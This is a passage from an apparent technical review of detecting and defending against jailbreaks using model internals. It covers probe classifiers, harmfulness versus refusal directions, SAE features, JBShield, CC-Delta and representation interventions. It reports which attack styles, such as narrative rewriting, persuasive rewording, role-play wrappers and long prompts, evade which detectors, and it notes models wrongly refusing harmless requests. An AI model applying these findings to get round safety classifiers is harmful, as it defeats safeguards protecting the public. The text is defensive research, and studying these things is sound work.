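The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get past earlier safeguards. At a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did almost as well as a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone, partly because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate language models. A probe that read all layers did better than one limited to a few.

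In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Per million exchanges, that is about 55,000 additional checks and 500 refusals. If one exchange in 10,000 were a real attack, at most 100 of the 500 refusals could be correct. Even so, the full system burdens users much less than refusing everything the probe flagged would.

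Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38% that an earlier paper reported for the previous system. In their own comparison, the previous system's rate was 0.073%, and two intermediate versions had rates of 0.036% and 0.038%, both lower than the final system's. The reduction in computation is a clearer improvement, as the final system used 3.5% as much as the previous one.

People trying to break the system also found only one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. A serious weakness was an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, and no attack obtained detailed answers to all eight. The system had the fewest serious weaknesses per attempt of the four tested, but an intermediate version had only two in 226,000 attempts, so the difference between the two could easily be chance.

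Google DeepMind's probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They use only the user's input, so their label is whether the request is harmful. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose thresholds using a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. They gave false alarms on harmless security questions less weight than missed attacks because they consider occasional mistakes on those questions acceptable.

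The table compares three ways of classifying the same requests: a linear probe that averages over tokens, the design selected in the paper, and a prompted language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Test | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
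| Ordinary long prompts wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Plain attack requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as narratives missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed almost every attack in long prompts because averaging dilutes a short harmful passage among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the maximum over tokens solves this but gives a long prompt many more chances to produce a high score by accident. One such probe caught every attack in long prompts but wrongly flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. As a compromise, the selected probe computes weighted averages over ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest. SALO also takes a maximum over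 the prompt, and its training data included no prompts longer than 400 tokens, so its false positive rate on long prompts needs testing.

The selected probe caught nearly all known jailbreaks, which apply fixed changes such as an added suffix to a harmful request. It missed over 40% of requests that a language model had rewritten as part of a narrative. Gemini 2.5 Flash also missed these most often, but half as often as the probe.

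Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide the clear cases and sent those with intermediate scores to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower weighted error than using either alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini products. The researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

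## Harmfulness and refusal as separate internal signals

Harmfulness and refusal may be separate signals inside a safety-trained model, even though the model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. The harmfulness signal is the part of the activations that represents a request as harmful, and the refusal signal is the part that makes the model decline. If the model uses harmfulness to decide whether to refuse, a jailbreak could make the request look harmless, or it could prevent a refusal even though the request still looks harmful. In the second case, a detector that reads the harmfulness signal could catch the jailbreak even when the model answers.

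Ordinary mistakes suggest that a model can refuse a request it internally represents as harmless, or answer one it represents as harmful. Llama 3 8B refuses the question "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", although a strangle is a common trading strategy. Chat models also answer some plainly harmful requests that don't use a jailbreak. But the responses alone aren't enough to identify the cause of these mistakes. Llama's activations may have represented the trading question as violent, or they may have represented it as harmless and the model refused anyway.

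### Different signals at different tokens

To distinguish these possibilities, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's message with those at the last token of the chat template, where most earlier work had computed the refusal direction. The models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Both tokens come at or after the end of the request, so their activations can draw on all of it.

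Deleting the template tokens that follow the user's message reduced refusals of AdvBench requests from 100% to 85% on Llama 2, from 98% to 81% on Qwen2 and from 96% to 59% on Llama 3. Much of the refusal signal may therefore form only after the message ends. However, a prompt without these tokens is also unlike anything in the chat training, which could weaken refusal by itself.

Zhao and colleagues then took two groups of requests that the model had handled correctly, refused harmful ones and answered harmless ones, and computed each group's mean activation μ at both tokens. For any other request, they scored its activation h at each layer:

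s(h) = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_answered harmless)

A positive score means that the request is closer to the group of harmful requests that the model refused. For requests that the model handled wrongly, the table shows which group they resembled on average.

| Request | At the last token of the message | At the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
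| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Activations at the end of the message grouped requests by harmfulness, while those at the end of the template grouped them by whether the model was about to refuse. The pattern held in all three models, although on Llama 2 the refusal grouping appeared only in later layers. Of the tokens from just before the end of the message to the end of the template, only the last message token sorted both kinds of mistake (accepting harmful requests and refusing harmless ones) by harmfulness.

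The result for harmful requests is less certain than the one for harmless requests. The paper's appendix suggests that the researchers used different sets of "answered" requests for the two tokens. For the message token, that set could include AdvBench requests that the model answers only when the template is missing. The refused group also came from AdvBench, so some of these requests may have been close to it because of similar wording.

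### A steering test that separates the two

Zhao and colleagues then computed two difference-in-means directions, a harmfulness direction at the last message token and a refusal direction at the last template token. On Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, but adding either one to harmless requests could produce refusals. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused refusal in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models.

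Both directions can cause refusal, so the researchers needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly", a word of agreement, if so and "No", a word of refusal, otherwise.

On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed answers to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. The researchers show this in detail for Qwen2 and report similar results for Llama 3 and other wordings of the question.

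The main comparison is flawed because the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but the refusal direction to every token of the prompt. At the later tokens, the refusal direction could push the model towards the word "No" whatever the activations represent about harm. In a further test on Qwen2, the researchers avoided this problem by applying the refusal direction only before the question. The model's answers about harmful requests hardly changed, which is better evidence that the refusal direction doesn't encode a judgement of harm, at least in that model.

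The harmfulness direction also varies more with the subject of the request than the refusal direction does. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. Subtracting this harmfulness direction from requests in its own category could make the model answer "No" every time. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning instead produced a "No" for only 32% of the same requests, and subtracting an average over all categories did so for 52%. A detector built from one kind of harm may therefore miss other kinds.

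### Jailbreaks and Latent Guard

To analyse jailbreaks, Zhao and colleagues averaged s(h) over all layers to give each prompt two scores: a harmfulness score at the last message token and a refusal score at the last template token. Persuasive rewording, a rewriting attack that argues for the request, made the harmfulness score negative for some prompts. Optimised suffixes and jailbreak templates, both wrapper attacks, generally made the refusal score negative, but some of these prompts kept a high harmfulness score. The researchers conclude that certain jailbreaks suppress refusal without reversing the model's "internal belief of harmfulness".

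Latent Guard, the detector they built on this finding, computes the group means from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and flags a prompt if its harmfulness score is positive. Its detection rate on jailbreaks is therefore the share that still score as harmful. The table gives the percentage of prompts that Latent Guard classified correctly, followed by the percentage for Llama Guard 3. All the jailbreaks tested had succeeded.

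| Test prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
| Jailbreak templates | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Harmful requests answered without a jailbreak | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmless requests refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

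Nearly all the optimised suffixes left the harmfulness score positive. Every template also left it positive on the two Llama models, but almost half of the templates made it negative on Qwen2. Persuasive rewording made it negative for 25% to 58% of prompts. Like the tests of SALO, these tests didn't include harmless requests in the same templates, so the templates themselves may have raised the score.

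Latent Guard did better than Llama Guard 3 in 11 of the 15 comparisons and worse in three. It adds almost no computation, because the model has to process the prompt anyway. However, some of its harmless examples came from XSTest, which also supplied the wrongly refused requests in the test, and some of its harmful examples came from Sorry-Bench, which also supplied the harmful requests the model answered. Llama Guard 3 was not prepared with examples from these benchmarks.

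Latent Guard did much worse on less familiar data. On OpenAI's moderation test set, the Qwen2 version classified only 20% to 51% of the examples correctly, depending on the category, compared with 50% to 94% for Llama Guard 3. Adding a small number of examples from the category, such as 50, raised the Qwen2 figures to between 83% and 95%. Zhao and colleagues note that many texts in this set are not clear instructions. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, the Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions caught about a third of the unsafe messages, and Llama Guard 3 caught 47%. The Llama 2 version caught 73% but also wrongly flagged almost two thirds of the safe messages.

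The researchers fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests barely changed. Latent Guard should therefore still flag them, although the fine-tuning was narrow and was not designed to alter the scores.

### Harm and refusal as SAE features

SAE features may show the same separation. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they took the ten features whose decoder columns lay closest to the refusal direction. They used a gradient-based approximation to activation patching to estimate how much each feature affected whether the reply began with "I", as in "I cannot help". They kept the 20 features with the largest estimated effect.

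To separate harm from refusal, they repeated this search for seven categories of harmful request. They classed the features that appeared in every category as refusal features (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) and the rest as harm features. Suppressing the refusal features produced more harmful answers than suppressing the harm features, even when the harm features matched the request's category. In Llama, suppressing the harm features alone had little effect.

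This sorting relies on overlap between categories, so a general feature for harm would be classed as a refusal feature. The search also covers only features close to the refusal direction, and Zhao and colleagues found that the overall harmfulness direction can be nearly perpendicular to it. So the harm features Yeo and colleagues found are probably only those most closely tied to refusal.

Those harm features influence the refusal features. The researchers multiplied the harm features' activations by −3 and measured the refusal features at the template tokens, where the refusal features are most active. The refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Doing the same to a random set of 100 times as many features reduced them by 5% and 19%. The probability of a response starting with "I" dropped by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random sets.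 SAE features normally don't take negative values, so the test may overstate how strongly the harm features affect the refusal features in ordinary use.

Yeo and colleagues then examined jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful requests rephrased to look harmless. They used GPT-4o to turn each jailbreak back into an openly harmful request, and kept the pairs in which the model refused the open version. The table shows how much less active the features were in the jailbreak than in its open version.

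| Model and outcome of the jailbreak | Drop in refusal features | Drop in harm features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, successful | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 2B, failed | 18% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, successful | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, failed | 10% | 5% |

In both models, refusal features fell about four times as much in successful jailbreaks as in failed ones. Harm features barely changed in Llama but fell substantially in Gemma, even when the jailbreak failed. The large changes occurred mainly at the template tokens.

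Yeo and colleagues also tested suffixes that frame the request as fiction or satire. These reduced the activity of the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, also suppressing the harm features made little further difference once the key word of the suffix had appeared. They suggest that such words affect the refusal features in much the same way as suppressing the harm features does. Another possible explanation is that the suffix had left little refusal activity to remove.

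Finally, they trained probes to separate plain harmful requests from harmless ones and tested them on successful jailbreaks. Because the model had answered the jailbreaks, they counted a probe as correct when it grouped them with the harmless requests. A probe on the refusal features did this for 85% of jailbreaks in Gemma and 66% in Llama, whereas a probe on the full activations did it for 52% and 3%. They treat the low figures as failures, but a probe meant to detect harm should group jailbreaks with harmful requests. The paper describes a test made up of plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, and a random control probe scored about the same as the 3% figure by calling nearly everything harmful, so that figure doesn't establish that harm remains readable in Llama.

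### Three accounts of what a jailbreak changes

The first account is that jailbreaks succeed by reducing "the model's perception of the prompt's harmfulness". *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky, 2024) found that a vector computed from one class of jailbreak could make other classes less effective, which suggested a shared mechanism. In an EACL paper, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested the account on seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests.

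They computed a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless versions that kept most of the words. In most of the models, activations at the end of the prompt had a lower cosine similarity with this direction for successful jailbreaks than for the plain requests. They also computed a vector for each type of jailbreak by taking the mean activation with the jailbreak minus the mean without it. They then subtracted this vector from the activations while the model answered jailbreaks that had previously succeeded. To find out how much of the effect came from harmfulness, they repeated this after removing the harmfulness direction from the vectors. The table shows the average attack success rate that remained.

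| Model | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without harmfulness | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

Removing harmfulness made the vectors much less effective on every model except MPT 7B, so the direction accounts for much of what the jailbreak vectors have in common. But the remaining part still worked better than a random vector on all seven. (The paper lists identical averages and standard deviations for the last two models in the middle column, so one entry may be a copying error.)

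The size of the drop in harmfulness also did not predict which attacks worked best. An attack involving poems caused one of the largest drops but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. A role-play attack on Qwen1.5 14B caused a much smaller drop and succeeded 96% of the time. Ball and colleagues conclude that reduced harmfulness is a central mechanism but not the only one. They suggest that a model may also detect harm without triggering refusal, or that its training to follow instructions may take precedence.

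In the second account, jailbreaks suppress refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues' results support this account for suffixes, and for templates on the Llama models. Yeo and colleagues' Llama results also fit, since refusal features fell much more than harm features. JBShield relies on a similar idea when it checks jailbreak prompts for the toxic concept.

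On the third account, the mechanism depends on the attack. *HARC* (2026) measured both signals while the model read prompts from three attacks, and found a different pattern for each. A role-play wrapper lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Prompts refined by a second model made the harmfulness signal negative, although the refusal signal was active. An attack that disguises the request as code lowered both. The second pattern is hard to explain if an active refusal signal in the prompt is enough to produce a refusal.

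For the first two attacks, both signals became strong again during the reply, which *HARC* interprets as too late to change the model's response. Another type of attack, which supplies the beginning of the reply, may not fit a two-direction account. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found no single direction at the first reply tokens that cleanly separated or controlled refusal and compliance.

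### Whether the studies measured the same thing

The first two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers took their measurements in different places.

| Study | Where it measures harmfulness | Where it measures refusal | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Last token of the user's message | Last template token | Average over all layers |
| Yeo and colleagues | Harm features, with the large changes mainly at template tokens | Refusal features, most active at template tokens | Features from all layers |
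| Ball and colleagues | End-of-instruction tag | No separate measure | One middle layer |

Ball and colleagues state in their 2024 preprint that their "last instruction token" is the tag that closes the instruction. This tag is part of the template, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly a refusal signal. The fall in harmfulness that Ball and colleagues report may therefore be partly a fall in refusal. Their direction can make models refuse harmless questions, which is consistent with it representing either harmfulness or refusal.

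Ball and colleagues anticipated this problem and computed a second direction from an average over all tokens of the request. With this direction, the drops were smaller on every model except MPT 7B, but the conclusions were similar. This still somewhat supports the first account, though less than the main results suggest.

Reading harmfulness at the last message token has a different weakness, because a message can end with any word or punctuation mark, while the template always ends with the same token. If the harmful requests in a dataset end differently from the harmless ones, the harmfulness direction will partly reflect the final token. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the identity of the last token explained the scores along a harm direction in 71 of 75 runs. After a correction for the last token, models trained on the same data recipe still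 had similar scores, so the direction also carried other information. Zhao and colleagues' steering results make it unlikely that their direction reflects only how messages end, but they have no similar check on their harmfulness scores for jailbreaks.

The third account fits the results best. Wrapper attacks keep the harmful words, so the harmfulness signal will probably remain, while rewriting attacks can remove the words that produce it. This matches most of Zhao and colleagues' results and two of the patterns in *HARC*. The exceptions suggest that the effect also depends on the model. Templates often lowered harmfulness on Qwen2 but not on the Llama models, and the rewritten requests from WildJailbreak lowered it far more in Gemma than in Llama.

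## Why a feature that marks jailbreaks need not suppress refusal

Most of the measurements so far compare a model's activations on jailbreaks with its activations on other prompts. They show which features change when a jailbreak succeeds, and it is tempting to conclude that these features make it succeed. The argument has three steps:

1. A feature is active on jailbreak prompts but not on plain harmful requests.
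2. The model answers the jailbreak prompts and refuses the plain requests.
3. Therefore, the feature suppresses refusal.

In their work on JBShield, Zhang and colleagues describe the activation of the jailbreak concept as the reason that jailbreak prompts "can change the model output from rejection to compliance". But a jailbreak wrapper changes many features at once, and some of them may not affect refusal. The jailbreak concept could therefore be active when a jailbreak succeeds and still not be what makes the model comply.

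### Other reasons a feature could mark jailbreaks

The feature may only detect the template around the harmful request. A role-play template contains words about characters, so a feature for fictional characters will be active whenever someone uses the template, even if the model refuses. Something else in the template, such as an instruction to ignore the rules, could weaken refusal without involving that feature.

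The feature and the loss of refusal may also share a cause inside the model. Suppose an early layer detects an instruction to stay in character, and this signal both activates a persona feature and weakens refusal. The persona feature would then be most active in the jailbreaks that work best, but removing it would not restore refusal.

The feature may also be a result of compliance rather than its cause. "Sure" and "yes" are among the top words for several of JBShield's jailbreak directions. These words would appear if the directions made the model comply, but they would also appear if earlier layers had already determined the reply and the activation reflected its opening words.

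Comparing failed and successful jailbreaks can help to narrow down what a feature does. A feature that only registers the wrapper should be equally active whether a jailbreak with that wrapper succeeds or fails. A feature that causes compliance, one that is a side effect of that cause, and one that results from compliance would all be more active in successful jailbreaks. To distinguish between these three, a researcher has to change the feature's activation and see how the reply changes.

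CC-Delta selects features using only prompts, not replies, so it doesn't compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones. Assogba and colleagues chose attacks that had succeeded at least 30% of the time on at least one model, then trained on prompts from five of the wrapper attacks without removing failed attempts. The undefended Llama 3.1 8B had an average safety score of 67.5 out of 100 on the test jailbreaks, so its training pairs probably include many jailbreaks that it would have refused. CC-Delta therefore selects features that change when a request is put inside a wrapper, whether or not the jailbreak succeeds.

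### An invented model

Suppose a model has three internal numbers: h, which measures how strongly the model represents a request as harmful; s, a signal that suppresses refusal; and T, a feature that is active on a role-play template. The model refuses whenever h − s is at least 1.

For a plain harmful request, h = 2, s = 0 and T = 0, so h − s = 2 and the model refuses. Adding the template leaves h at 2 but sets s to 2 and T to 1, so h − s = 0 and the model answers. The table shows what happens if a researcher changes these numbers while the model processes the jailbreak.

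| Change | h | s | T | h − s | Model's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Answers |
| Set T to 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Answers |
| Set s to 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Refuses |
| Add 1.5 to h | 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | Refuses |
| Set s and T to 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Refuses |

T perfectly separates these jailbreaks from plain requests, yet setting it to 0 has no effect. Setting s to 0 restores refusal because the template worked by raising s. Adding 1.5 to h also restores refusal, although the jailbreak never changed h.

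On these prompts, s and T always change together, so recording more activations from the same prompts would not show which of the two matters.

### Necessity, sufficiency and mediation

A researcher can test whether a feature explains a jailbreak by comparing its value on the plain request, m_P, with its value on the jailbreak, m_J, and swapping the two values.

- The feature is necessary for the jailbreak if setting it to m_P in the jailbreak prompt makes the model refuse.
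- It is sufficient if setting it to m_J in the plain request makes the model answer.
- It mediates the jailbreak's effect if the jailbreak changes the feature and that change affects the reply.

Let A(x, m) be the probability that the model answers prompt x when the researcher holds the feature at m. With P for the plain request and J for the jailbreak, the total effect of the jailbreak is

A(J, m_J) − A(P, m_P)

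The necessity test measures how much of this effect disappears when the feature returns to its plain value:

A(J, m_J) − A(J, m_P)

The sufficiency test measures how much of the effect the feature produces by itself:

A(P, m_J) − A(P, m_P)

In the invented model, the total effect is 1. Both tests give 1 for s and 0 for T. They also give 0 for h, because h has the same value in both prompts. So h influences refusal but does not mediate this jailbreak.

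The two tests can disagree when several features suppress refusal. Suppose the model refuses when h − s₁ − s₂ is at least 1, with h = 2 as before. If a jailbreak sets both s₁ and s₂ to 2, removing either leaves the total at 0 and the model still answers, so each is sufficient but neither is necessary. If the jailbreak sets both to 0.75, the total is 0.5 and the model answers. Removing either raises the total to 1.25 and restores refusal, so both are necessary and neither is sufficient. An ablation with no effect therefore doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant, so researchers need to test features in groups as well as individually.

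Showing that a change in a feature is necessary for a jailbreak requires starting with jailbreaks that succeed and getting coherent refusals after the intervention. Otherwise, an intervention that merely breaks the model could pass the test. Sufficiency is harder to show by accident, because the intervention must make the model usefully answer a request it normally refuses. Showing that the feature mediates the jailbreak also requires measuring whether the jailbreak itself changes the feature, at the same layer and tokens and by about the amount used in the test. Kumar and Ahuja use their LOCA method to look for this kind of evidence in individual jailbreaks.

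### Information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use

Researchers met the same problem with probes before applying them to jailbreaks. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words, uses the grammatical information that linear probes can read from its activations. For each property, the researchers removed the information and checked whether BERT's word predictions got worse.

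They trained a linear classifier to predict the property and removed the directions it relied on. They repeated this on what remained until no linear classifier did much better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal. The table shows its accuracy afterwards.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
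|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes identified phrase boundaries with far higher accuracy than the 59% expected from guessing, but removing this information didn't harm BERT's predictions at all. Removing part-of-speech information harmed them much more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much BERT depended on the information.

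In the top row, removing grammatical relations lowered BERT's accuracy from 94% to 7%, but removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12%. The drop is therefore not strong evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations, since most of it could have come from deleting so much of the activation.

Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed other information along with each property. They gave the correct label back to the model as an extra input and retrained the output stage. Accuracy returned to over 92% for five properties but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so in that case they had probably removed other useful information.

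Elazar and colleagues' phrase-boundary result applies only to the layer and task they tested. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for random directions. Ablating a jailbreak feature at one late layer could likewise miss an effect that the feature had in earlier layers.

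*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a similar test on GPT-2 that removed the 96 of 144 attention heads most essential for reading a given property. Probe accuracy again did not predict how much the model relied on the property. The paper warns that removing the heads may also remove confounding information. Likewise, if ablating a "role-play" direction restores refusal, the direction may have contained something besides role-play.

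### What successful steering shows

Unlike a probe, JBShield and CC-Delta change the features, and the model starts refusing. In JBShield's ablations, weakening the jailbreak concept alone cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 12%. This is good evidence that moving activations along the direction v_j affects refusal, but v_j may combine several properties of a jailbreak, and its label may describe a property that has no effect on refusal.

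JBShield computes v_j from the whole difference between jailbreak and harmful activations. In the invented model, the template changes (h, s, T) by (0, 2, 1), so v_j is this vector divided by its length, √5. JBShield would subtract √5 v_j, which sets both s and T to 0 and restores refusal. Suppose T corresponds to the word "persona" in the model's vocabulary, while s corresponds to no recognisable word. "Persona" would appear among the top words for v_j, and a reader might conclude that weakening the persona concept had stopped the jailbreak, when only the change in s had restored refusal.

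The words for some of JBShield's directions are clearly poor explanations of their effects. On Vicuna-13B, the jailbreak concept for role-play templates produced "list", "points" and "Character". Weakening only this concept cut the templates' success rate from 100% to zero. On Llama-2-7B, the concept produced "ains", "ola", "GridView" and "vre", and the same change cut the success rate from 60% to zero. Lists and GridView, a programming term, are unlikely to suppress refusal. JBShield may also steer at a different layer from the one that produced these words, which is another reason not to use them to explain its success. There is no better evidence for the label "persona" on Mistral-7B, although it sounds more plausible.

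JBShield's other change, strengthening the toxic concept, is like adding 1.5 to h. Zhang and colleagues believe that jailbreaks leave the toxic concept active, so in their view this step adds to a signal that is still present. The step would also work if they were wrong. If a jailbreak lowered h from 2 to 0.5 and left s at 0, adding 1.5 would bring h back to 2 and the model would refuse. We therefore can't infer from its success whether the jailbreak had reduced the model's harm signal.

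The ablations show that both changes contribute to the defence on average, which is a good practical reason to use both. They do not cleanly test necessity, because JBShield subtracts a fixed amount at every token instead of restoring the values from the matching plain request. A test of sufficiency would add the jailbreak concept to plain harmful requests and check whether the model answered them, but the JBShield paper does not describe one.

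The best evidence for CC-Delta is its success against attacks it wasn't trained on. Assogba and colleagues take this to suggest that it finds "features tied to the jailbreak mechanism rather than surface-level formatting". The result does make it unlikely that CC-Delta merely undoes the formatting of its training templates, but the attacks may not all work through the selected features. If the steering vector has a component that promotes refusal, that component could defeat many attacks, just as adding to h would defeat any attack that raised s to 2.

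The CC-Delta ablations support the way the method selects features on Llama, but don't test whether losing those features caused the jailbreaks to succeed. That could be tested by switching the features off in a plain harmful request and checking whether the model answers it.

Assogba and colleagues note that all 25 top features on Llama become less active inside the jailbreak, and suggest that jailbreaks often work by suppressing such features. Some of the features may instead depend on where the request appears. A plain request comes at the start of the user's message, whereas a wrapped one may follow several paragraphs of other text. Features that respond to the start of a message would turn off inside any long wrapper, even a harmless one. This would fit the features' labels, most of which have nothing obvious to do with harm. Repeating the selection with wrappers that don't weaken refusal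 would show how many of the same features are selected. Assogba and colleagues acknowledge that explaining behaviour through individual SAE features is still difficult, and propose controlled experiments on what these features do.

### Missing controls

The JBShield paper reports no control that subtracts a random vector of the same length as v_j, and the CC-Delta paper reports none that replaces its selected features with the same number of random ones, scaled to give an equally large steering vector.

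Such controls matter because a large enough push in almost any direction can stop harmful answers by breaking the model. In the CC-Delta paper, all three activation-steering methods did this when nothing limited the loss of utility.

At moderate strengths, JBShield and CC-Delta would probably outperform random vectors. When Ball and colleagues subtracted random vectors on seven other models, the jailbreaks still succeeded more than half the time, while subtracting vectors computed from jailbreaks stopped most of them. CC-Delta's advantage over plain difference-in-means steering also suggests that the choice of vector matters, at least on some models.

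Passing this control would rule out general disruption but wouldn't identify the part of the vector responsible. A researcher could look for that part by splitting JBShield's direction into a component along the refusal direction r̂ and a remainder u:

v_j = (r̂ᵀv_j) r̂ + u

If subtracting only the refusal component restored refusal and subtracting only u did not, the attack-specific content in u would be irrelevant, even if all the readable words came from it. If subtracting u also restored refusal, u would deserve further investigation. The refusal direction would have to come from separate prompts at the same layer. Ball and colleagues followed a similar plan in their experiment without the harmfulness direction, and found that both parts of the jailbreak vectors had some effect.

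### Interventions that fail on unfamiliar jailbreaks

An intervention can also work on the prompts used to develop it but fail on others. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, tested for this by applying interventions to both plain harmful requests and unfamiliar jailbreaks. They argue that an intervention that acts on the model's general representation of harm should work on both.

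They trained two kinds of intervention on 10,000 harmful and 60,000 helpful instructions. ReFT changes an activation according to

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

where R, W and b are learned. It rewrites the part of the activation that lies along the directions in R. LoFiT adds a learned vector to the output of an attention head.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The jailbreak figures are averages over six types of attack, and the last column averages five tests of mathematics and coding. Conditional steering and affine concept editing change activations without training the model.

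| Method | Plain harmful requests answered | Jailbreaks answered | Mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT | 6.0% | 44.3% | 43.3% |
| LoFiT | 2.5% | 44.9% | 43.6% |
| Conditional steering | 2.0% | 40.5% | 43.9% |
| Affine concept editing | 3.2% | 9.3% | 7.3% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.0% | 7.8% | 44.1% |
| LoFiT with added reasoning | 0.0% | 10.4% | 44.3% |

Models modified with ReFT and LoFiT answered almost half of the jailbreaks, including over 70% of those that a second model had refined, even though they appeared to solve the problem when tested only on plain requests. Affine concept editing resisted jailbreaks much better, but almost destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics and write code. Circuit breakers preserved that ability, but Yang and colleagues report that the model often produced incoherent text instead of a clear refusal.

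The failures suggest that ReFT and LoFiT learned something narrower than harm, such as the typical wording of harmful requests. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the LoFiT version answered 40% of jailbreaks but refused 33% of safe questions from XSTest, which fits this explanation. The interventions may instead have captured harm but been too weak to overcome a separate signal that the jailbreaks added. The attack success rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

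The last row of the table shows COCA (concept concentration), the method Yang and colleagues propose. They rewrote the training replies so that the model first names any harmful concepts in the request and then decides whether to refuse. Training on these replies lowered LoFiT's average failure rate on jailbreaks from 44.9% to 10.4%. The kind of intervention was the same, so at least part of the original weakness came from the training data.

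Yang and colleagues also try to explain the failures with a theorem. They claim that, in the general case, any non-constant change that makes activations independent of harm distorts them more than replacing every activation with the mean would. This is false as stated. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for harm and an unrelated one for topic. Replacing only the harm coordinate with its mean removes all information about harm and preserves the topic, with less distortion than replacing both. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

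### When a correlation is enough for a detector

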